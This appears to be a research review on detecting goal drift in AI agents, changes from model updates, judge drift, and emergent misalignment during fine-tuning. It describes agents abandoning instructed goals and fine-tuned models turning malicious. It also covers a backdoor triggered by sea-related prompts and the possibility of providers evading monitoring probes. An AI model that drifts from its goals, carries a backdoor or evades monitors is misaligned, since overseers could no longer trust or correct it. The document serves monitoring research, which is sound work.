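The portfolio experiments on goal drift address a more practical question than the bandit tasks. Arike and colleagues ran four models from 2024 for 30 simulated quarters, with 20 random seeds per condition. Under pressure from news and emails, models given plain instructions ended with drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93 when told to maximize profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when told to minimize emissions. Telling the models that their assigned goal was their only one and that they should ignore the other significantly reduced drift in every case.

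In a harder version, the agent had instructions to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the right purchases in all 240 runs, even after 64 quarters of pursuing profit, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16. The agents were generally worse at selling the stocks they no longer needed than at buying the right ones.

Two further experiments tested possible causes of the drift. The first replaced the temporary phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single word. Drift was much lower for nearly every model, so distance from the instructions can't explain most of the drift. The second kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with meaningless strings, and drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that the agents imitate their own earlier behavior, although most of the correlations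 behind that conclusion were not statistically significant.

Imitation may also explain why many newer models, which hardly drifted on their own, picked up drift from GPT-4o-mini's transcript. In the hardest takeover test by Menon and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini pursued a temporary goal for 32 quarters, then managed the portfolio for another ten before a newer model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to a drift score of zero within ten quarters. In the simpler takeover experiment, all ten runs per model continued from the same GPT-4o-mini transcript, so the results may partly reflect that transcript. Most of the models recovered much better in a second setting, where they had to decide the order of patients in an emergency room.

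### What a filter would add to a drift score

Menon and colleagues calculate drift in each quarter as

0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned investments − misaligned investments) / total budget

This score depends on old decisions as well as new ones. Suppose an agent takes over a portfolio with 10 units of misaligned stock, receives one new unit of budget per quarter, and always invests it correctly but never sells anything. After ten quarters, half of the portfolio is misaligned and the score is still 0.5. Several models behaved much like this. The researchers count this behavior as drift because the instructions told the agent to use the whole budget, but it may be due more to a failure to sell than to a change of goal.

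A filter could treat the goal as the hidden state, with purchases and sales as separate outputs, and estimate the probability that the agent is currently pursuing the competing goal. Each new purchase would be strong evidence that it is. Unsold stock would be weaker evidence, because agents that keep to their instructed goal also tend not to sell.

The observer would have to give such a filter the raw decisions rather than the score, because the score carries its last value forward through quarters in which the agent doesn't invest. Suppose an agent buys misaligned stock with probability 0.1 under its instructed goal and 0.8 under the competing one, and switches between the goals with probability 0.02 per quarter. If the probability of the competing goal starts at 0.05, one misaligned purchase raises it to 0.37. After two more quarters without investments, it should be 0.38. If the filter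 counts the two carried-forward values as new purchases, it reaches 0.97 after only one actual decision.

The filter would need several assumptions:

- **How an agent behaves under each goal.** Undisturbed runs with each instruction can provide these probabilities, but only for the same model and similar prompts.
- **How often goals change.** The rate probably depends on the emails and news the agent has read, so an observer who can't see them has to use an average.
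- **Which explanations are possible.** Some of Menon and colleagues' models seemed to identify the right goal but pursued it badly. A filter with only two goals would tend to report this as a change of goal.
- **What the agent copies.** If agents imitate the actions in their context, the filter needs past purchases as an input, much as a model of a habitual bandit player needs a choice kernel. Otherwise it will treat every imitated purchase as new evidence about the goal.

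The filter also requires that the weights stay fixed during the run. For the first step, an observer who can save the context and rerun the model can do better by measuring the probability of a misaligned purchase directly. This measurement would not show whether the cause was a new goal, imitation or a misunderstood instruction.

These studies fitted their formulas to finished records or measured each step separately, and none ran a filter on a language model's outputs while the model was working. One of Menon and colleagues' experiments would make a good first test of such a filter. They changed the agents' instructed goal from profit to emissions after 15 quarters, and the agents then almost always followed one goal or the other completely. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal. A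 filter given only the trades should detect the GPT and Gemini models' switch within a few quarters and report no switch for the other two models.

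## Detecting changes from retraining and model updates

A filter for goal drift within a context assumes that the model's weights stay fixed, but they can change when a developer retrains the model or a provider replaces the one it serves. The observer may then want to know whether the model has changed (*change detection*) or what the new version is like. Change detection often takes little effort, but it can reveal almost nothing about the new version's goals.

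Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, treats monitoring a deployed model as choosing a score to calculate from each interaction, such as whether the model refused, and a rule for raising an alarm when the scores depart from their earlier pattern.

### CUSUM

Suppose an update raises the rate of an unwanted behavior from 1 percent of a model's outputs to 3 percent. Each output is evidence for or against this change, measured by the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability at the new rate to its probability at the old rate. An output with the behavior counts ln(0.03/0.01) = 1.10 *nats* (the unit of information for natural logarithms), and one without it counts ln(0.97/0.99) = −0.020 nats. The average output contributes 0.03 × 1.10 − 0.97 × 0.020, or about 0.013 nats, after the update and −0.009 nats before it.

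The *CUSUM* procedure (short for cumulative sum), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up this evidence:

1. Start the sum at zero.
2. After each output, add its log likelihood ratio.
3. If the sum is below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold.

With a threshold of ln 1,000, or 6.9, the alarm comes roughly 6.9/0.013 = 525 outputs after the update. By then the model has shown the behavior about 16 times, compared with the five expected at the old rate. Without the third step, a long unchanged period would push the sum far below zero, and the evidence after the update would first have to bring it back up to zero.

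CUSUM controls the rate of false alarms, usually measured by the *average run length*, which is the average number of outputs before an alarm when nothing has changed. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) explain in *E-detectors* that a threshold of ln(1/α) guarantees an average run length of at least 1/α, which is 1,000 outputs here. That guarantee is very cautious in this example, because the average run length is more than 100,000 outputs if the old rate is 1 percent. An observer who can simulate the unchanged model could therefore choose a lower threshold and detect the update sooner.

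If the observer knows both rates, no procedure with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM. But the new rate is usually unknown. A CUSUM designed for a rise to 3 percent would detect a rise to 10 percent after about 75 outputs. If the rate rose only to 1.5 percent, the average output would still lower the sum, and the alarm could take a very long time. Shin and colleagues address this by averaging several detectors designed for changes of different sizes.

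### Bayesian online changepoint detection

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, don't require the observer to specify the new rate. Their method is a filter whose hidden state is the *run length*, the number of observations since the last change. It also needs a *hazard* H, the assumed probability of a change at each step. After each output, the observer does the following:

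1. For every possible run length, calculate how probable the new output is, using only the earlier outputs from that run.
2. Multiply the probability of each run length by the result.
3. Move a share 1 − H of each product to a run length one step longer. Add up the remaining shares and assign them to a run length of zero.
4. Divide by the total, so that the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose the behavior occurred in 12 of the last 1,000 outputs, and five of them were in the last 100. The observer's prior is equivalent to having seen one occurrence in 50 earlier outputs. If nothing has changed, the next output has a 13/1,050, or about 1.2 percent, chance of showing the behavior. If a change came 100 outputs ago, the chance is 6/150, or 4 percent. Seeing the behavior in the next output would multiply the odds that a change came 100 outputs ago by about 3.2, and not seeing it would multiply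 them by about 0.97.

The observer gets an estimate of the new rate and the probability that a change occurred. When the model's assumptions hold, changes reported with 95 percent probability are real 95 percent of the time, but if the hazard is wrong, the method guarantees no limit on false alarms. Adams and MacKay also assume that the values before and after a change are independent. This discards useful information about language models, because an updated model usually resembles its predecessor in most respects.

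### E-processes

An *e-process* limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. It works like the wealth of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the model has changed. If nothing has changed, the gambler can't expect to gain. In our example, the gambler's wealth could triple after each output that shows the behavior and fall by 2% after each output that doesn't. At the old rate, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 0.98, which is about 1.

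The probability that such a gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, a result known as *Ville's inequality*. An observer who raises the alarm at $20 therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, no matter how long they monitor or how often they check. CUSUM, by contrast, will raise a false alarm if it runs long enough.

This protection can slow detection. If the rate rises at the start, the gambler typically reaches $20 after about 230 outputs. If it rises after 1,000 unchanged outputs, the gambler has already lost nearly everything and needs about 930 more outputs to reach $20. A gambler who bets less while there is no evidence of change loses less. Shin and colleagues instead start a new gambler at every output and track either the largest fortune or the total. Tracking the largest gives CUSUM again, which limits how often false alarms occur rather than the chance of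 ever having one.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use an e-process to compare two versions of a model on the same prompts. A scoring program rates each output, for example for toxicity. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier prompts, looks for scores that distinguish the versions. If b is the old version's score and b′ the new one's, the wealth is multiplied by

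(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

Here ε is the largest change the observer will tolerate. If the versions differ by no more than ε, the network can gain at most ε on average, and dividing by exp(ε) cancels that gain.

The researchers fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training and saved ten checkpoints of each. For Llama 3, the test detected even the checkpoints closest to the original almost 80 percent of the time within 2,000 prompts. False alarms stayed below 5 percent. In another comparison, the most toxic version had been fine-tuned on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, not deliberately made less likely to refuse. An observer therefore can't safely rely on an update's purpose to decide which behaviors to check.

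### Tests of deployed models

Users of a commercial model rarely have the old version for comparison, but they can save its answers. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" and record the log probabilities of the most likely first tokens (words or word parts) in the reply. These values vary slightly between identical requests, partly because servers process requests in changing groups. The test therefore averages each token's log probability over several requests and measures how much the averages differ between two periods. To judge whether chance could explain the difference, it shuffles the requests between the periods many times and recalculates the difference each time.

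The log-probability test had an AUC of 0.915 on 290 altered versions of five small models. AUC is the probability that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so guessing would give 0.5. Comparing answers to 100 algebra questions gave an AUC of 0.878, and the uncertainty ranges of the two results overlap considerably. But at GPT-4.1 prices, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year with log probabilities and $332 with the algebra questions.

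Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints (each one model offered by one provider) every hour for over four months. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, and 34 of the changes affected models with publicly available weights. They set a high threshold to avoid false alarms, but no provider they contacted confirmed a specific change, so they couldn't determine how many of the suspected changes were real.

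Only 23 percent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the output. It looks for *border inputs*, prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely answer. At a low sampling temperature, even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. For example, if an update raises one of two tied tokens' scores by 0.02, that token's probability rises from 50 to 50.5 percent at a temperature of 1, but to 88 percent at a temperature of 0.01. For a prompt with a clear favorite, the same update would have no visible effect at the lower temperature.

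The researchers searched 131 endpoints for border inputs by sending single-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that gave more than one answer. They found at least one on 78 percent of the endpoints. In a benchmark like the earlier one, five border inputs gave an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The best competing method that sees only outputs reached 0.61 at that price and 0.88 for $67.

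The monitoring covered a separate set of 53 endpoints over 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice that the provider Together AI had replaced a Mistral model with a different one. Daily checks used only three answers per prompt. When two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model gives the same answer all three times a quarter of the time. To handle this, the study averaged over prompts and counted a change only if the shift lasted at least four days, so in live use its alarms would come at least four days late.

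### Why a sensitive alarm says little about goals

These tests are sensitive because almost any change to a model shifts its output probabilities slightly. Retraining does this, but so do new graphics processors, compressed weights and an edited system prompt. One suspected change in the log-probability study was probably a different way of displaying the same tokens. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded answers to as many as 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went unnoticed for weeks. Such bugs are worth detecting, but they don't change the model's goal.

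The size of a detected change doesn't help much in identifying what the model learned. A single step of fine-tuning on ordinary conversations can change the response to "x", and nothing in that response indicates what the training was about. If one update in 50 changes a model's goals, an observer with a perfect change detector should put the chance of a changed goal at 2 percent after an alarm.

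The absence of an alarm can be more informative than an alarm, since a model with the same weights and instructions has not drifted through retraining. But this requires a test that misses very few changes, and both tests have trouble with *LoRA*, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. After one training step on a small Qwen model, LoRA had moved the weights about 3,000 times less than ordinary fine-tuning. A provider could also recognize the monitoring prompts and return stored answers.

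### Learning what shifted

Some newer detectors describe a change as well as detect it. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that bets on each new observation using its current estimate of what has changed. After each observation, it estimates when the change happened and trains a classifier to distinguish the observations before and after that point. The payoff of the next bet is the classifier's score for the next observation minus its average score on a calibration set from before the change. The detector must choose the classifier before seeing that observation, so it can adapt freely without using hindsight. The false-alarm guarantee is only approximate because a finite calibration set gives an imperfect average, but 30 calibration examples were enough in the paper's tests.

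In one version, a language model proposes yes-or-no questions for the classifier to use. When the researchers raised the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance from 52 to 88 percent, this version found the right question and was the fastest of the practical detectors.

They also tested the method on a known update to an AI scribe that drafts clinical notes at the University of California, San Francisco. After the update, doctors restructured the notes and removed redundant material less often, and rheumatologists independently reported that the notes were better organized. Those reports make the drop in edits easier to interpret, because doctors would also edit less if they merely trusted the drafts more.

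### When the judge changes

Many monitors use a second language model as a judge. If the judge's provider updates it, the scores can fall even though the monitored system hasn't changed. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, adds a set of *anchors*, old outputs that people have already rated, and has the current judge keep rescoring them. The outputs and their human ratings never change, so any shift in the gap between those ratings and the judge's scores must come from the judge.

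Li first tested what the paper calls the industry default, a z-test on recent gaps, repeated after every new observation at a 5 percent significance level. It raised false alarms on 75 percent of unchanged streams of assistant answers and 67 percent of unchanged streams of summaries. Each test has a 5 percent false-alarm rate, so even 27 independent tests would produce at least one false alarm 75 percent of the time. An e-process on the same assistant-answer stream gave false alarms in 3 percent of runs.

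The full system runs one e-process on the anchors and another on the product's scores. It blames the judge if the anchor alarm comes first, or follows the product alarm within a set number of items called the guard window. Otherwise it blames the product. The main tests used 200 anchors, with one rescored after every five items, and a change at item 300 of 1,200:

| Change to the judge | Assistant answers | Summaries |
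|---|---|---|
| New model version, more lenient | Detected in 60 of 60 runs | Detected in 50 of 60 runs |
| Stricter instructions, guard window of 50 | Product wrongly blamed in 29 of 120 runs | 5 of 120 |
| Stricter instructions, guard window of 300 | Product wrongly blamed in 10 of 120 runs | 0 of 120 |

The system needs enough anchors, rescored often enough, to detect a change in the judge in time. With 50 anchors and one rescoring per 20 items, it attributed 48 of 60 simulated judge changes on assistant answers to the product. Half of the 120 runs in the table also contained a real decline in the product, and Li counts "judge" as the correct verdict for these. This is reasonable as a first step, because a changed judge makes the product scores unreliable, but the team would still have to repair the judge and rescore the outputs to find the decline.

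When an observer compares a few saved versions of a model, it is simpler to keep all the outputs and score them with the same fixed judge, so that a later change to the judge doesn't affect the comparison.

### Behavioral change during fine-tuning

Developers can follow a model during training by saving *checkpoints*, copies of its weights at intermediate steps. Much of the research using checkpoints concerns *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects too.

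*Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (Arnold and Lörch, 2025) looks for the point in fine-tuning where the distribution of a model's outputs changes fastest, without deciding beforehand which behavior matters. A language model then labels the outputs by aspects described in plain English, such as alignment or verbosity, and the paper calculates how much of the total change each aspect captures. A label computed from an output can't contain more information about the change than the output itself, so no aspect's share can exceed 100 percent. The shares can overlap, because a misaligned answer may also be shorter. The paper also found that behavior changed later in training than a peak in gradient size would suggest, which is a good reason to measure behavior directly.

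Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, tracked hallucination and "evil", meaning an intention to harm or manipulate, while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical or mathematical data. Each type of data had a normal, a mildly misaligned and a strongly misaligned version. They saved a checkpoint every two steps, and GPT-4.1-mini scored its answers separately for each trait from 0 to 100.

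With misaligned medical data, hallucination scores rose sharply from step 2, and evil scores began to rise between steps 14 and 16. By step 20, the evil score was 31 in the mild run and 47 in the strong run. With misaligned mathematical data, the hallucination score rose above 60, but the evil score stayed below 1.

*Emergent Misalignment* presents hallucination as an early warning that comes 18 to 22 checkpoints before malicious behavior. That lead equals 36 to 44 steps, which is hard to reconcile with the reported onset times. For malicious behavior that began by step 16, hallucination would have had to start before training. The lead may refer to other points on the curves, such as their peaks. Measured from the reported onsets, it is about seven checkpoints at most.

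A rise in hallucination is also not a very specific warning of malicious behavior. Hallucination rose in all four runs with misaligned data, but malicious behavior followed in only two. If the misaligned medical examples contained false claims, the training taught hallucination directly, so its early appearance would not be surprising. The study used only one model and one run per condition, so the traits may appear in a different order in other models or runs.

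### What checkpoints and fixed probes add

Changes are easier to identify when every checkpoint gets the same probes. *Value Drifts* (2025) asks a model the same value-related questions at several steps of post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It classifies the stances in the answers, then measures how far they moved and when. It reports that preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, gives only a weak signal for changing the model's values when both answers in a pair express similar values.

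With checkpoints, the observer knows when each update happened and can sample as many answers as needed from a state that doesn't change during the test. In our example, the observer would need about 770 outputs from each of two checkpoints to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise from 1 to 3 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. The observer can also go back and ask an old checkpoint a question nobody had thought of when it was saved, which is impossible with a person or a mouse.

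Two models that give similar answers may have learned different things. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained 297 checkpoints of Llama-3.1-8B on different mixtures of political preferences and grouped them by how often their answers agreed with one party. Some models in the same group had the same first two stages of training but very different mixtures in the last, including opposite extremes. An observer with only the agreement score couldn't distinguish these training histories, and two such models might respond differently to further training.

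Probes also miss behavior that they don't trigger. Qureshi describes an experiment in which researchers mixed harmful seafood recipes with normal recipes in the training data. The resulting model usually behaved normally but became misaligned when a prompt mentioned the sea, even in an unrelated context. If such a trigger occurs in one of every 1,000 ordinary prompts, a random set of 115 probes has an 89 percent chance of missing it, and repeating the same probes at each checkpoint doesn't improve the odds. Richter and colleagues say that their test is not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors.

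A model's activations may reveal some changes that its answers don't. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) gives each checkpoint 115 neutral prompts and records the activations in one layer before the model answers. It then averages these activations and measures where the average falls along seven directions that represent traits such as honesty, power-seeking and sycophancy. The method takes little computation, but it requires choosing the traits in advance, and averaging over neutral prompts could hide a change that appears only with a rare trigger.

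### A proposed state-space model for checkpoints

All of these measurements could go into one state-space model. None of the studies discussed here has fitted one to a language model's checkpoints, so this is a proposal. Let xₖ be the levels of several behavioral traits at checkpoint k, and let uₖ describe the training before the next checkpoint, such as its data, method and number of steps. The transition model could be

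xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + Buₖ + wₖ

where B gives the effect of each kind of training on each trait and w is random change. For probe i, the observation model could be

P(behavior) = 1 / (1 + exp(−dᵢ − cᵢ · xₖ))

where dᵢ sets how common the behavior is on that probe and cᵢ how strongly it depends on each trait. Activations could serve as a second kind of observation with their own error.

A Kalman filter improves the estimate at each checkpoint by using evidence from neighboring checkpoints. Suppose a behavior occurs in about 2 percent of outputs and the observer samples 200 outputs per checkpoint. The estimated log odds of the behavior then have a standard error of about 0.51. If the log odds typically move by 0.1 between checkpoints, the filter reduces this error to about 0.21. Without the filter, reaching that error would take around 1,100 outputs per checkpoint.

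However, the same filter would respond slowly to a sudden change. If the rate jumped from 1 to 3 percent, its estimate would move only about 18 percent of the way to the new log odds at the next checkpoint and would take four checkpoints to get past halfway. The medical runs show that misalignment can appear within a few checkpoints, so the transition model should allow occasional large jumps, for example by combining the filter with a changepoint detector.

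*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) could be a starting point for the transition model. It estimates how much a trait changes between checkpoints by adding a selection term and a transmission term, as in the Price equation from evolutionary biology. The selection term covers traits that become more common because they occur with rewarded outputs. In three runs, the estimates agreed closely with separately measured changes, although much of that agreement comes from the large changes at the first transition.

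Estimating B would require several training runs with different data, because one run isn't enough to separate the effect of its data from random change. The six runs by Park and colleagues would allow a small first test. An observer could fit the model to five of them, give the filter only the hallucination scores from the sixth, and check whether it predicts the rise in malicious behavior in medicine and the lack of a rise in mathematics.
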